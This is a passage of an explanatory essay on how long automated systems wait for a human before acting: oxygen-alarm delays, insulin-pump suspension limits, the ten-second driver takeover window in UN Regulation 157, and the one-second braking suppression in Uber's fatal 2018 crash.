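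At the original setting, a tenth of the patients accounted for 57 per cent of the overall alarm rate, and even their rates often changed during their stay. Changing the settings for just those patients might spare nurses many alarms without delaying alarms for other patients.

All these figures come from simulations. They show how many alarms a setting would remove, but not whether any of those alarms mattered. Welch and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company that made the monitors, did not check whether the suppressed alarms called for treatment. McGrath and colleagues did not link alarms to treatment or outcomes either.

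Some units have made the change. McCauley and colleagues widened the Mayo unit's limits from 90–95 per cent to 86–97 per cent, doubled the delay to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. Alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. The babies spent half their time in the target oxygen range both before and after. This is reassuring about their oxygen levels in general, but a study of 40 babies could easily miss a rare emergency in which a few seconds mattered.

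The unit made its changes in stages, so we can roughly estimate the effect of the delay. After it lengthened the delay for low readings from 10 to 20 seconds, with the same limits and the original sensor, alarms fell from 10 an hour to 6. The rate rose to 8 in the next stage, when the unit introduced the new sensor and kept the 20-second delay, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates* (Mammone, 2014) compared two neuroscience intensive-care units. Oxygen alarms fell in the unit that adopted a lower limit and a longer delay, and rose in the other.

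### Counting depth as well as time

A fixed delay is the same whether a reading is one point below the limit or twenty. Medtronic's *Alarm Management Features for Pulse Oximetry Monitoring* describes SatSeconds, a feature of Nellcor oximeters that multiplies the number of points below the limit by the number of seconds and sounds the alarm when the total reaches a set value.

Suppose the limit is 90 per cent and the alarm sounds at 50 SatSeconds.

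| Steady reading | Points below the limit | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1 | 50 seconds |
| 88% | 2 | 25 seconds |
| 85% | 5 | 10 seconds |
| 80% | 10 | 5 seconds |

This setting alerts the nurse ten seconds sooner than a fixed fifteen-second delay would for a reading of 80 per cent, and 35 seconds later for a reading of 89. That makes sense if harm grows faster at lower saturations, but multiplying the depth of the drop by its duration gives only a rough measure of harm. Two points below the alarm threshold for 25 seconds may be less dangerous than ten points below it for five.

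This rule could miss repeated short dips, so an override sounds the alarm after three drops below the limit within 60 seconds, whatever the total. For example, a five-second dip to 86 per cent adds only 20 SatSeconds, but the third such dip in a minute triggers the alarm. If the dips start 40 seconds apart, however, the override does not apply, because no 60-second period contains three of them.

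### What a delay can hide

The main objection to alarm delays concerns repeated dips. Curry and Jungquist describe a hypothetical patient with undiagnosed sleep apnoea who has received an opioid after surgery. His alarm repeatedly sounds for about 30 seconds and then stops. When the nurse wakes him, he is alert and asks for more pain relief. The nurse gives it and, worn down by the alarms, stops responding to them, and the patient dies during the night.

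Opioids can delay the arousal that normally ends each pause in breathing. If oxygen falls far enough, the brain can no longer rouse the sleeper, and breathing does not restart without help. The fatal drop in oxygen begins like the harmless ones before it. A thirty-second delay before paging the nurse would suppress many of the earlier alarms, which were a sign that the patient was at risk. But in this example the nurse heard the alarms and ignored them because there were so many, so removing the delay would not have saved him. Reporting the repeated drops to the nurse as a pattern might have saved him.

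Some other patients deteriorate in ways an oxygen alarm detects late, even with no delay. A patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may breathe faster and so keep a normal oxygen saturation until the illness is advanced. Lynn and Curry (2011), in *Patterns of unexpected in-hospital deaths*, compare such monitoring to a fire bell that rings only after a dangerous fire has been detected. Fifteen seconds makes little difference when the decline takes hours. The remedy is a better trigger, such as an early complaint of breathlessness that a nurse takes seriously.

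The delay before an alert can be much longer for slower warning signs. In the trial reported in *Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* (2024), the system notified nurses only after a patient's heart rate, breathing rate or temperature had been outside its limits for more than 14 minutes.

Supporters of delays cite Dartmouth, where in 2007 the hospital began monitoring every patient on a 36-bed orthopaedic ward, with an 80 per cent oxygen limit and a total of 30 seconds before the nurse's pager went off. Staff had first tried tighter settings, and in one trial run nurses began ignoring many of the alerts. Curry and Jungquist report that under the new system emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. When the hospital extended the system, surgical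 wards also improved, but medical wards, where such emergencies were rarer, did not. The programme's leaders accept that with these settings nurses learn of some deterioration later, in exchange for fewer needless alarms.

These outcomes in real patients show that continuous monitoring with a delay can work better than the occasional checks that came before it. Because the comparison is only with those checks, it cannot show whether a shorter delay would have prevented more emergencies or caused more alarm fatigue.

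Randomised trials have found smaller benefits. Khanna and colleagues studied 798 surgical patients in two groups. Nurses for one group received an alert whenever a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90 per cent. Nurses for the other group made routine checks every four hours and received automatic alerts only below 80 per cent, the limit used at Dartmouth. Over 48 hours, the median time patients spent below 90 per cent was 71 minutes in the first group and 104 in the second. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and emergency calls did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that alarm fatigue may have kept nurses from doing more.

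Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled randomised trials and estimated that continuous monitoring reduced the odds of death by 30 per cent, with a plausible range from a 64 per cent reduction to a 29 per cent increase. They rated their confidence as very low. The trials compared monitoring with standard care, so they do not isolate the effect of an alarm delay. That would take a trial in which only the delay differed between groups. It would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths, because few patients die: only 11 of Khanna and colleagues' 798 patients died in hospital.

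## Insulin pumps that stop delivery for up to two hours

Some insulin pumps alert the user immediately and stop delivering insulin while they wait for a response, whereas the delay on an oxygen monitor only postpones the alarm.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. A pump gives them a small continuous dose, called basal insulin, and larger doses at meals. Too much insulin makes blood glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures and coma. With too little insulin, blood glucose rises and the body burns fat instead, producing acids called ketones. A large build-up of ketones causes diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Users commonly aim for a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

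Low glucose is particularly dangerous at night. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011) notes that low readings lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures, that the body's defences against low glucose are weaker at night, and that an unconscious patient may not respond to an alarm. Medtronic's Paradigm Veo pump, on sale outside the United States since 2009, therefore stops insulin by itself when glucose is low, a feature called low-glucose suspend or threshold suspend.

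### The two-hour cycle

The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) describes how the feature works on the MiniMed 530G, a closely related American pump. A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes. When the reading falls to a limit the user has chosen, between 60 and 90 mg/dL, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin, and what it does next depends on the user.

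| User's response | Insulin delivery | Earliest next suspension, if glucose is low |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off for two hours, then on | Four hours after insulin resumes |
| Accepts the suspension | Off for two hours, then on | 5 to 60 minutes after insulin resumes, depending on a setting |
| Cancels the suspension | On again at once | 5 to 60 minutes after cancelling, depending on the same setting |

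This is a hand-over window, because the pump has already alerted the user and the pause is meant to keep them safe until they respond. If they don't respond within two hours, the pump resumes the programmed dose, even if the glucose reading is still low.

Suppose a sleeping user's glucose reaches the limit at 11 pm and they don't wake. Insulin stays off until 1 am, and the pump cannot stop it again until 5 am. Over a longer period, an unresponsive user can be without insulin for at most a third of the time. A user who accepts every suspension and uses the shortest repeat setting could be without it for 96 per cent of the time.

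The four-hour gap prevents the pump from suspending insulin repeatedly unless a human agrees. But pressing a button while half asleep counts as agreement, and the FDA warns that repeated suspensions raise the risk of ketoacidosis, especially if the first one was a mistake. The gap also means that if the user's glucose falls dangerously low at 3 am, the pump cannot stop the insulin on its own.

### A limit set by the harm of the pump's own action

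A longer delay on an oxygen monitor is risky because the nurse learns of the problem later. The insulin pump has already sounded its alarm, but the time it can stop delivery still needs a limit because going without insulin eventually becomes dangerous. Pumps typically use rapid-acting insulin, which leaves the body with little in reserve once delivery stops.

The sensor may also be wrong. It measures glucose in the fluid under the skin. Readings from the type used in the main American trial differed from reference blood measurements by an average of 13.6 per cent. If a reading is falsely low, the pump stops delivering insulin to someone who still needs it.

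A designer can therefore ask how long the action would be tolerable if it were triggered by mistake. Sherr, Palau Collazo and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Safety of nighttime 2-hour suspension of Basal insulin* by stopping basal insulin for two hours at random during the night, whether or not glucose was low. They concluded that the suspension was safe.

Unlike the rule for office agents, this way of setting a limit doesn't require an estimate of when the human will answer. Researchers can measure the harm of the action in advance. However, the method gives only a maximum. It shows that a two-hour stop is tolerable, but not that the stop does any good.

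### What the trials found

The ASPIRE In-Home trial was the largest test of whether the suspend feature helps patients. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes to a pump with the feature or one without it. Both groups had glucose sensors and alarms. Participants were aged 16 to 70 and had each had at least two long episodes of low glucose at night during a two-week trial period beforehand. The study lasted three months, and those with the suspend feature had to keep it on from 10 pm to 8 am.

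The main measure of benefit combined how far glucose fell below 65 mg/dL with how long it stayed there, much as SatSeconds does for oxygen. The average night-time episode scored 37.5 per cent lower with the suspend feature. Patients with the feature also had fewer episodes, averaging 1.5 a week compared with 2.2. Average glucose over the preceding months, estimated from a blood test, hardly changed in either group.

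Four people, all in the group without the feature, had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because all four would fall in that group about 7 per cent of the time even if the feature made no difference. Medtronic funded the trial, and its staff helped collect and analyse the data.

The FDA accepted that the trial had met its goals but considered patients' exposure to the feature too limited to rule out worse glucose control. The study lasted only three months and required patients to use the feature only at night. Morning urine tests found at least a trace of ketones 5.2 per cent of the time with the feature and 3.8 per cent without it. No patient had a recorded case of ketoacidosis, but those with possible symptoms did not always have the blood tests needed to confirm it.

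A second trial, in Australia, randomly assigned 95 people, with an average age of 18.6, to six months with either an ordinary pump or one that suspends delivery automatically. It counted episodes of low blood sugar that caused a seizure or coma or left the patient needing someone's help. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 34.2 episodes per 100 patient-months with the ordinary pump and 9.5 with automatic suspension.

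The adjustment matters a great deal because the suspension group started with 129.6 episodes per 100 patient-months, compared with 20.7 in the other group. A group with a rate that high would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Newswise's *Sensor augmented insulin pump therapy reduces rate of severe hypoglycemic events*, a press release about the trial, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the feature can help those most at risk, who have trouble noticing when their glucose is low. It adds that Medtronic supplied the pumps and sensors.

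Both trials compared suspension with no suspension, so they support having the feature but cannot show whether one hour or three would work better than two.

### After a full two hours

Most suspensions were much shorter than the maximum. In ASPIRE, 43 per cent of night-time suspensions ended within five minutes, and about 20 per cent lasted the full two hours. Full suspensions still occurred regularly, roughly once every six nights of sensor use. An earlier three-week test in 31 adults, *Insulin pump therapy with automated insulin suspension in response to hypoglycemia*, recorded 166 suspensions, 20 of which reached the maximum.

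Bergenstal and colleagues followed the glucose readings after 1,438 full night-time suspensions. The FDA's summary gives the averages.

| Time since insulin stopped | Average reading (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 |
| 1 hour | 69.8 |
| 2 hours (insulin resumes) | 92.6 |
| 3 hours | 144.7 |
| 4 hours | 168.8 |
| 5 hours | 174.3 |

Average glucose rose by only 4 mg/dL in the first hour and 23 in the second, then by 52 in the third, after insulin had resumed. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for a while after the pump stops, and new insulin takes time to act. A designer who looked only at readings from the two-hour suspension would therefore underestimate its effect. The time limit on an action with delayed effects has to come before the harm appears.

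When insulin resumed, 33 per cent of readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours later 4 per cent were, and the share above 200 had risen from 2 to 26 per cent. Patients whose readings were still low when insulin restarted therefore seldom stayed low for long. The researchers did not know whether patients had eaten, so food may explain some of the recovery. They also selected these suspensions by length, so some users may have been awake and accepted them.

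If the user wakes and eats sugar to treat the low glucose but doesn't restart the pump, their glucose can rise too high, because the sugar and the missing insulin both raise it. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, a position statement by Italian diabetes associations, calls this "double treatment" and advises women who have eaten sugar to restart basal insulin as soon as their glucose is normal.

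The timer also failed during ASPIRE. One participant's pump stopped insulin four times, for about 4.7 to 6.8 hours each time, far beyond the two-hour maximum. The participant was not harmed, and the FDA reports that the fault was later fixed.

### Stopping earlier and restarting sooner

Newer pumps can act before glucose reaches the limit. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes systems such as Medtronic's MiniMed 640G and Tandem's Basal-IQ, which stop insulin when they forecast low glucose. Basal-IQ can restart insulin as soon as glucose begins to rise.

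Medtronic's later MiniMed 780G offers both kinds of suspension when its automatic dosing is off. It keeps the two-hour maximum but can restart insulin after 30 minutes if the glucose reading is at least 20 mg/dL above the low limit and the pump predicts that the reading will soon be more than 40 mg/dL above it. With a limit of 70 mg/dL, the average reading in ASPIRE would have reached the required 90 only after about 115 minutes. The rule would make little difference in a typical full-length suspension, but it could end one much sooner if a falsely low reading returned to the correct level.

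If the user clears the alert during a suspension, the 780G must deliver insulin for 30 minutes before it can suspend again, compared with as little as five minutes on the 530G. If the user never clears the alert, the gap between suspensions is four hours, as on the 530G.

The 780G can also alert people near the user. If nobody responds within ten minutes of a low-glucose suspension, the pump sounds a siren and displays a message requesting emergency assistance. Anyone within earshot then has a chance to help well before the suspension reaches its two-hour limit.

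### Time limits on automatic dosing

Some pumps adjust the basal dose continuously, so they need limits on giving too much insulin as well as too little. In automatic mode, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G has a maximum and a minimum delivery rate. If the pump has been at its maximum for four hours, or its minimum for two and a half, something may be wrong with the sensor or the insulin supply, so the user must measure their blood glucose with a finger prick and enter the result.

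Until they do, the pump uses a temporary fixed rate. Medtronic's *Safe Basal* says that if the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump leaves automatic mode and returns to the user's manual settings. Missing sensor data, or a blood measurement that differs from the sensor reading by at least 35 per cent, can start the same 90-minute period.

These calls can annoy users. One 670G user complained online that the minimum-delivery alarm woke them, sometimes twice in a night. Another turned off the sound, put the pump where they wouldn't notice its vibration, and let it drop into manual mode. We can't tell from two complaints how often users leave automatic mode, but the second shows how a safety check can fail when people get tired of responding to it.

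The 780G allows more time at every stage.

| | MiniMed 670G | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Time at minimum delivery before a check | 2½ hours | 3 to 6 hours, depending on the reason |
| Time at maximum delivery before a check | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| Time at the fixed rate before manual mode | 1½ hours | 4 hours |
| Total from reaching maximum delivery to manual mode | 5½ hours | 11 hours |

Longer limits reduce night-time calls but let a wrong reading control the dose for longer. In a three-month study of the 780G with a newer sensor, adults spent 80 per cent of their time in the target range by the final stage, and the researchers recorded no device-related severe hypoglycaemia. The study had no control group, so it cannot show whether the longer limits helped.

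The 780G is still in use. MiniMed (2026) lists it for people aged seven and over with type 1 diabetes and for adults with type 2. The technical guide to MiniMed's Flex pump has sections on when suspension is unavailable and how the pump leaves automatic mode.

Returning to manual settings isn't always safe. The 780G calculates its temporary fixed rate from the user's recent insulin history to limit the risk of low glucose. The manual rate may have been set months ago, and the pump warns the user if that rate would deliver much more insulin than they normally need. A fallback that nobody has used for a long time needs checking before the system depends on it.

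The same pump has an optional feature called auto suspend, which sounds an alarm and stops all insulin if the user presses no button for a set number of hours. A user who is inactive for that long may be unconscious, and continued insulin could make that worse. After a low-glucose suspension, by contrast, the pump resumes insulin if the user doesn't respond for two hours, because the missing dose is becoming the greater danger.

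## Automated lane keeping: ten seconds for the driver to take over

A car waiting for its driver has to keep steering and braking in traffic, whereas an insulin pump waiting for its user only has to withhold insulin. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions under which carmakers may sell cars with automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods. Where national law allows it, the driver may meanwhile do something else, such as watch a film on the dashboard screen. Engineers call this level 3 automation, in which the car does all the driving but can call the driver back.

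The system works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways. The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened and be able to take over.

### From the call to the stop

The regulation refers to the call as a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop as safely as the circumstances allow.

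| Time since the call | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and stops any film or other entertainment on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Steps up the warning and adds a vibration or other physical cue |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| At standstill | Switches the system off, and stays put until the driver moves it |

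If the driver does not respond during this hand-over window, the system goes to a safe state by default. Until the manoeuvre starts, the system must keep driving. It may slow down, but it normally may not stop unless the traffic requires it. Ten seconds is the minimum, and the rule sets no maximum, so a manufacturer may give the driver longer.

During the manoeuvre the car should aim to slow by no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 14 km/h each second. The table shows how far it travels if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

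| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds of driving | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking to a stop | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
| Total time | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |

If the car slows from 130 to 80 km/h over the ten seconds, the total distance falls from 524 metres to about 353.

### When there is no time for ten seconds

A planned event is one the car knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on its route. The car must call the driver early enough that it will stop before reaching the event if the driver never responds. At a steady 130 km/h, that means calling at least 524 metres before the exit.

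Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are unplanned events, and the car must call the driver as soon as it detects one, which may be late. The original version of *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) limited the system to 60 km/h and required a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in less than three seconds. The driver therefore cannot count on ten seconds' notice of a hazard, so the car must be able to deal with it alone, including by stopping for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any operating speed. Braking from 60 km/h at 4 m/s² takes 35 metres, which is within the required sensor range.

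If a collision is so close that only braking at 5 m/s² or more can prevent it, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking as hard as necessary or swerving without waiting for the driver. Once the danger has passed, the system carries on driving.

The car may also start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, such as losing its power supply or brakes, because it may no longer be able to drive safely for ten seconds. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures they will treat this way.

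The driver may also become unable to respond. The car has to call at once if the driver unfastens the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. Detecting a driver who has fallen asleep or lost consciousness takes longer. The car looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and if it hasn't detected at least two kinds of sign in the last 30 seconds, it must treat the driver as unavailable. It then warns the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must make the call, which starts the ten-second window.

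These delays run one after another, so if a driver passes out just after the car has registered the necessary signs of availability, 55 seconds can pass before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel about two kilometres in that time. The regulation lets the car judge the driver unavailable sooner, so a manufacturer can shorten the total delay with better monitoring.

### How long drivers take

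Researchers usually measure takeover time from the call to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds.

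Drivers holding a phone or other device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over than drivers who were not. Those who had already taken over once in the experiment were one second faster the next time. In a handful of studies, drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone, which supports the regulation's ban on purely visual calls.

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a longer time budget, meaning the time between the call and the hazard or other limit ahead. The slowest group took 19.79 seconds and had a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent drivers think the call is, so a slow response to a less urgent call does not show that the driver needed all that time. Drivers who respond quickly to an urgent call may also respond poorly.

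The averages also don't show how slow some drivers are. Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers, made this point in a later talk, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), and added that collisions come from the outliers. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times follow a log-normal curve, a skewed shape that often fits response times, about 8 per cent of them would need more than seven seconds and about 1 per cent more than ten.

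### Touching the wheel and driving well

A driver can grab the wheel quickly without knowing what is happening on the road. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 publications on takeovers and separates physical readiness from conscious control. Physical readiness, such as having hands back on the wheel, takes about the same time in very different situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The review counts a takeover only from the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually identify this as the moment the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel.

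Even a deliberate input may be a bad one, because drivers with little time tend to overreact. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them.

Regulation 157 deals with part of this problem. During a call to take over, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance because their eyes are on the road or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering, braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. After the hand-over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, and automatic emergency braking stays on.

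But a driver can glance at the road without understanding the situation. Someone who looks up from a film, grips the wheel and takes over after two seconds has ended the window eight seconds early, possibly before noticing a lorry in the next lane. A longer window would not help this driver, but a display that explains the takeover request might, as might a short period of shared control.

### Does the evidence support ten seconds?

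Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that tested particular time budgets and recommended one. These are five of them.

| Budgets tested (seconds) | Speed (km/h) | Recommended budget (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 72 | 5 |
| 5, 7 | 120 | 7 or more |
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | Not given | 10 |
| 3, 7, 11, 15 | 60 | 15 |

Ten seconds is well within this range, but the recommendations are weaker evidence than they look, because eight of the eleven studies recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. Their results show that shorter budgets were worse, but not at what point extra time stops helping. The study that tested budgets of up to a minute is more informative, and it found ten seconds acceptable. An earlier review of 17 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, also concluded that ten seconds was adequate, while another concluded that anything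 under seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

Another approach is to add up the time the driver needs. Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds across the studies in their list that reported one. The recommended budgets left another 6.00 seconds on average for the driver to assess the situation and act. The total is 8.65 seconds, so ten would leave 1.35 to spare. The older drivers who had been reading averaged 4.33 seconds to take over, which brings their total to 10.33 seconds, slightly more than the minimum.

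This evidence makes ten seconds a reasonable figure for a typical driver, but doesn't show that ten is better than eight or twelve. Liang and colleagues argue against any fixed figure. They want the car to predict how long its driver will take in the current traffic, and add a buffer. The prediction would have to be good, since an overconfident one would shorten the window for the drivers who most need it. The window can also be too long, because drivers may dismiss a very early call as a false alarm, much as nurses learn to ignore a monitor.

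Missing the deadline also has different consequences in the experiments and on the road. In many of the experiments, a driver who takes over too late crashes into an obstacle. Under the regulation, the car starts to brake after ten seconds, and the driver can still take over while it slows, which allows up to nine more seconds at 130 km/h. Ten seconds therefore doesn't have to be enough for the slowest driver, as long as the stop itself is reasonably safe.

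### Stopping in a live lane

A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard to the people inside it and everyone behind it, and hazard lights help only if other drivers see them in time. The danger grows with the speed of the surrounding traffic. In a slow queue, the cars behind are already close to stopping, but on a clear motorway they may arrive at 130 km/h.

The British government considered the system in 2020 and 2021, when the regulation still limited it to 60 km/h (37 mph) and the car would stop in its own lane if the driver did not take over. In April 2021 it announced that cars with the system could legally count as self-driving up to that speed, if they had the necessary approval and no evidence cast doubt on their ability to drive themselves. In effect, the government accepted the risk of a stop in lane at low speed. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for rules that give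 the driver long enough to take over and ensure that the car copes safely if they do not, but it does not specify a number of seconds.

The 2023 version of the regulation raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and dealt with the objection more directly. A car may use the system above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. During the manoeuvre, it must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. It normally waits at least three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes. If heavy traffic or a failed sensor prevents it from reaching a better place, it still stops in its lane.

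Because stopping on a motorway is dangerous, the window also shouldn't be too short. If the car stopped after waiting only four seconds, it would do so for many drivers who were about to respond. Waiting a few more seconds means fewer unnecessary stops, as long as the car can still drive safely. After a severe failure it can't be relied on to do that, which is why it is then allowed to stop at once.

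### Letting go just before a crash

In 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reported on sixteen crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

That was too little time for a usable hand-over, whatever the reason the system released control. The fastest group in Zhang and colleagues' analysis took 0.69 seconds just to begin a response. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second and needs nearly 50 metres to stop under hard braking.

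When Autopilot switched off, the cars were already about to hit something it had failed to avoid, so the finding does not show that switching off caused the crashes. It also does not show that Tesla designed the system to switch off so that the company could blame the driver. Switching off would not keep a crash out of the official records, because the regulator's reporting rules cover crashes in which such a system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds.

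Autopilot is also a different kind of system: it is driver assistance, or level 2, and the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. The UN has separate rules for such systems, *UN Regulation No 171* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). Under those rules, responsibility never passes to the car, so in principle there is no hand-over to time. In practice, drivers' attention drifts, and a driver who has stopped watching needs time to take over. The regulation's introduction warns that the better such a system is, the more its driver will trust it and the less they will supervise it.

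Regulation 157 does not allow this kind of release in the cars it covers. Once an emergency manoeuvre has begun, the system may not end it until the risk of collision has gone or the driver switches the system off. If the driver tries to switch it off, the system may even delay switching off until the danger has passed. Uber's test car, by contrast, delayed braking for a second when it detected a collision risk.

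### The rules in 2026

Regulation 157 is still in force and now covers buses, vans and lorries as well as cars. Germany's vehicle authority granted the first approval in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page that tracks changes to the regulation, counts 59 countries and other parties applying it in June 2025. The United States is not one of them. The page's summaries of the four supplements adopted since the 2023 version cover data recording, references to other rules, electrical interference, restarting the system, and the roads on which it may change lanes, but mention no change to the ten seconds.

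In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader regulation for fully automated driving, which also covers vehicles without ordinary driver controls. A car with nobody aboard who can drive must stop by itself or ask remote staff for help. The regulation was expected to take effect within about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but a formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a related proposal to stop applying Regulation 157 to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules.

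China published a mandatory standard on the same day as the UN notice. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the driver of a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes it unsafe to reach the roadside.

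## Uber's test car: one second in which braking was held back

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Uber relied on a human operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car held back its brakes for one second and, unlike a car under Regulation 157, gave no signal when its waiting period began.

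The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had added its own driving system to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a mapped test route with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h).

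### How action suppression worked

The one-second delay, called action suppression, applied only in emergencies. Automatic braking could slow the car at no more than 7 m/s², and that deceleration could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit.

During that second, the system suppressed braking while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. If she did not and the danger remained, the system checked whether braking within the limits would now prevent the collision. If so, it braked up to the limits. If not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but it did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

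These rules worked badly together because a situation counted as an emergency only if braking within the limits could not prevent the crash. A second later, the car would be closer to the hazard and would normally need to brake even harder. It could therefore brake firmly only if something had changed, such as the pedestrian moving out of the way or the system correcting an error about her position. In most real emergencies, the system would wait a second and then slow gently. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the NTSB's investigation describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such situations.

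Action suppression was a work-first window, but Uber also expected the operator to act during it. That made it a silent window, one that starts without any signal to the human expected to act. She had to spot the hazard herself, and even then she could not tell whether the car had also detected it and was about to brake. Some software, such as a coding tool with a hidden countdown, has the same fault.

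Accounts differ on when the system alerted the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says it did so as the suppression began. The NTSB's final report says the system gave no alert at that point, and the report's timeline puts the alert a second later.

### Why Uber added the delay

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, in which the system would make an extreme manoeuvre to avoid a hazard that did not exist. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed needless braking, but they make the worry plausible.

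Uber's reasoning for holding back braking resembles the case for delaying an oxygen alarm. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. The blogger jefftk disagreed in *Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), arguing that a system with so many false alarms was not ready for public roads. He worked at Google, whose parent company also owns Uber's competitor Waymo.

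A delay is much more dangerous in a car than in most oxygen alarms. A car travelling at 45 mph needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and waiting one second adds another 20 metres. Uber's car also delayed braking only in emergencies, when it had the least time to spare.

### The last six seconds

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

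| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her, and the system classifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | The system classifies her as a vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
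| 2.6 | 44.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | She is a bicycle again, fully in the car's path, and steering around her is no longer possible. **Action suppression begins** |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | **Action suppression ends.** The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
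| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel, which switches the system off |
| 0 | about 39 | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | The operator brakes |

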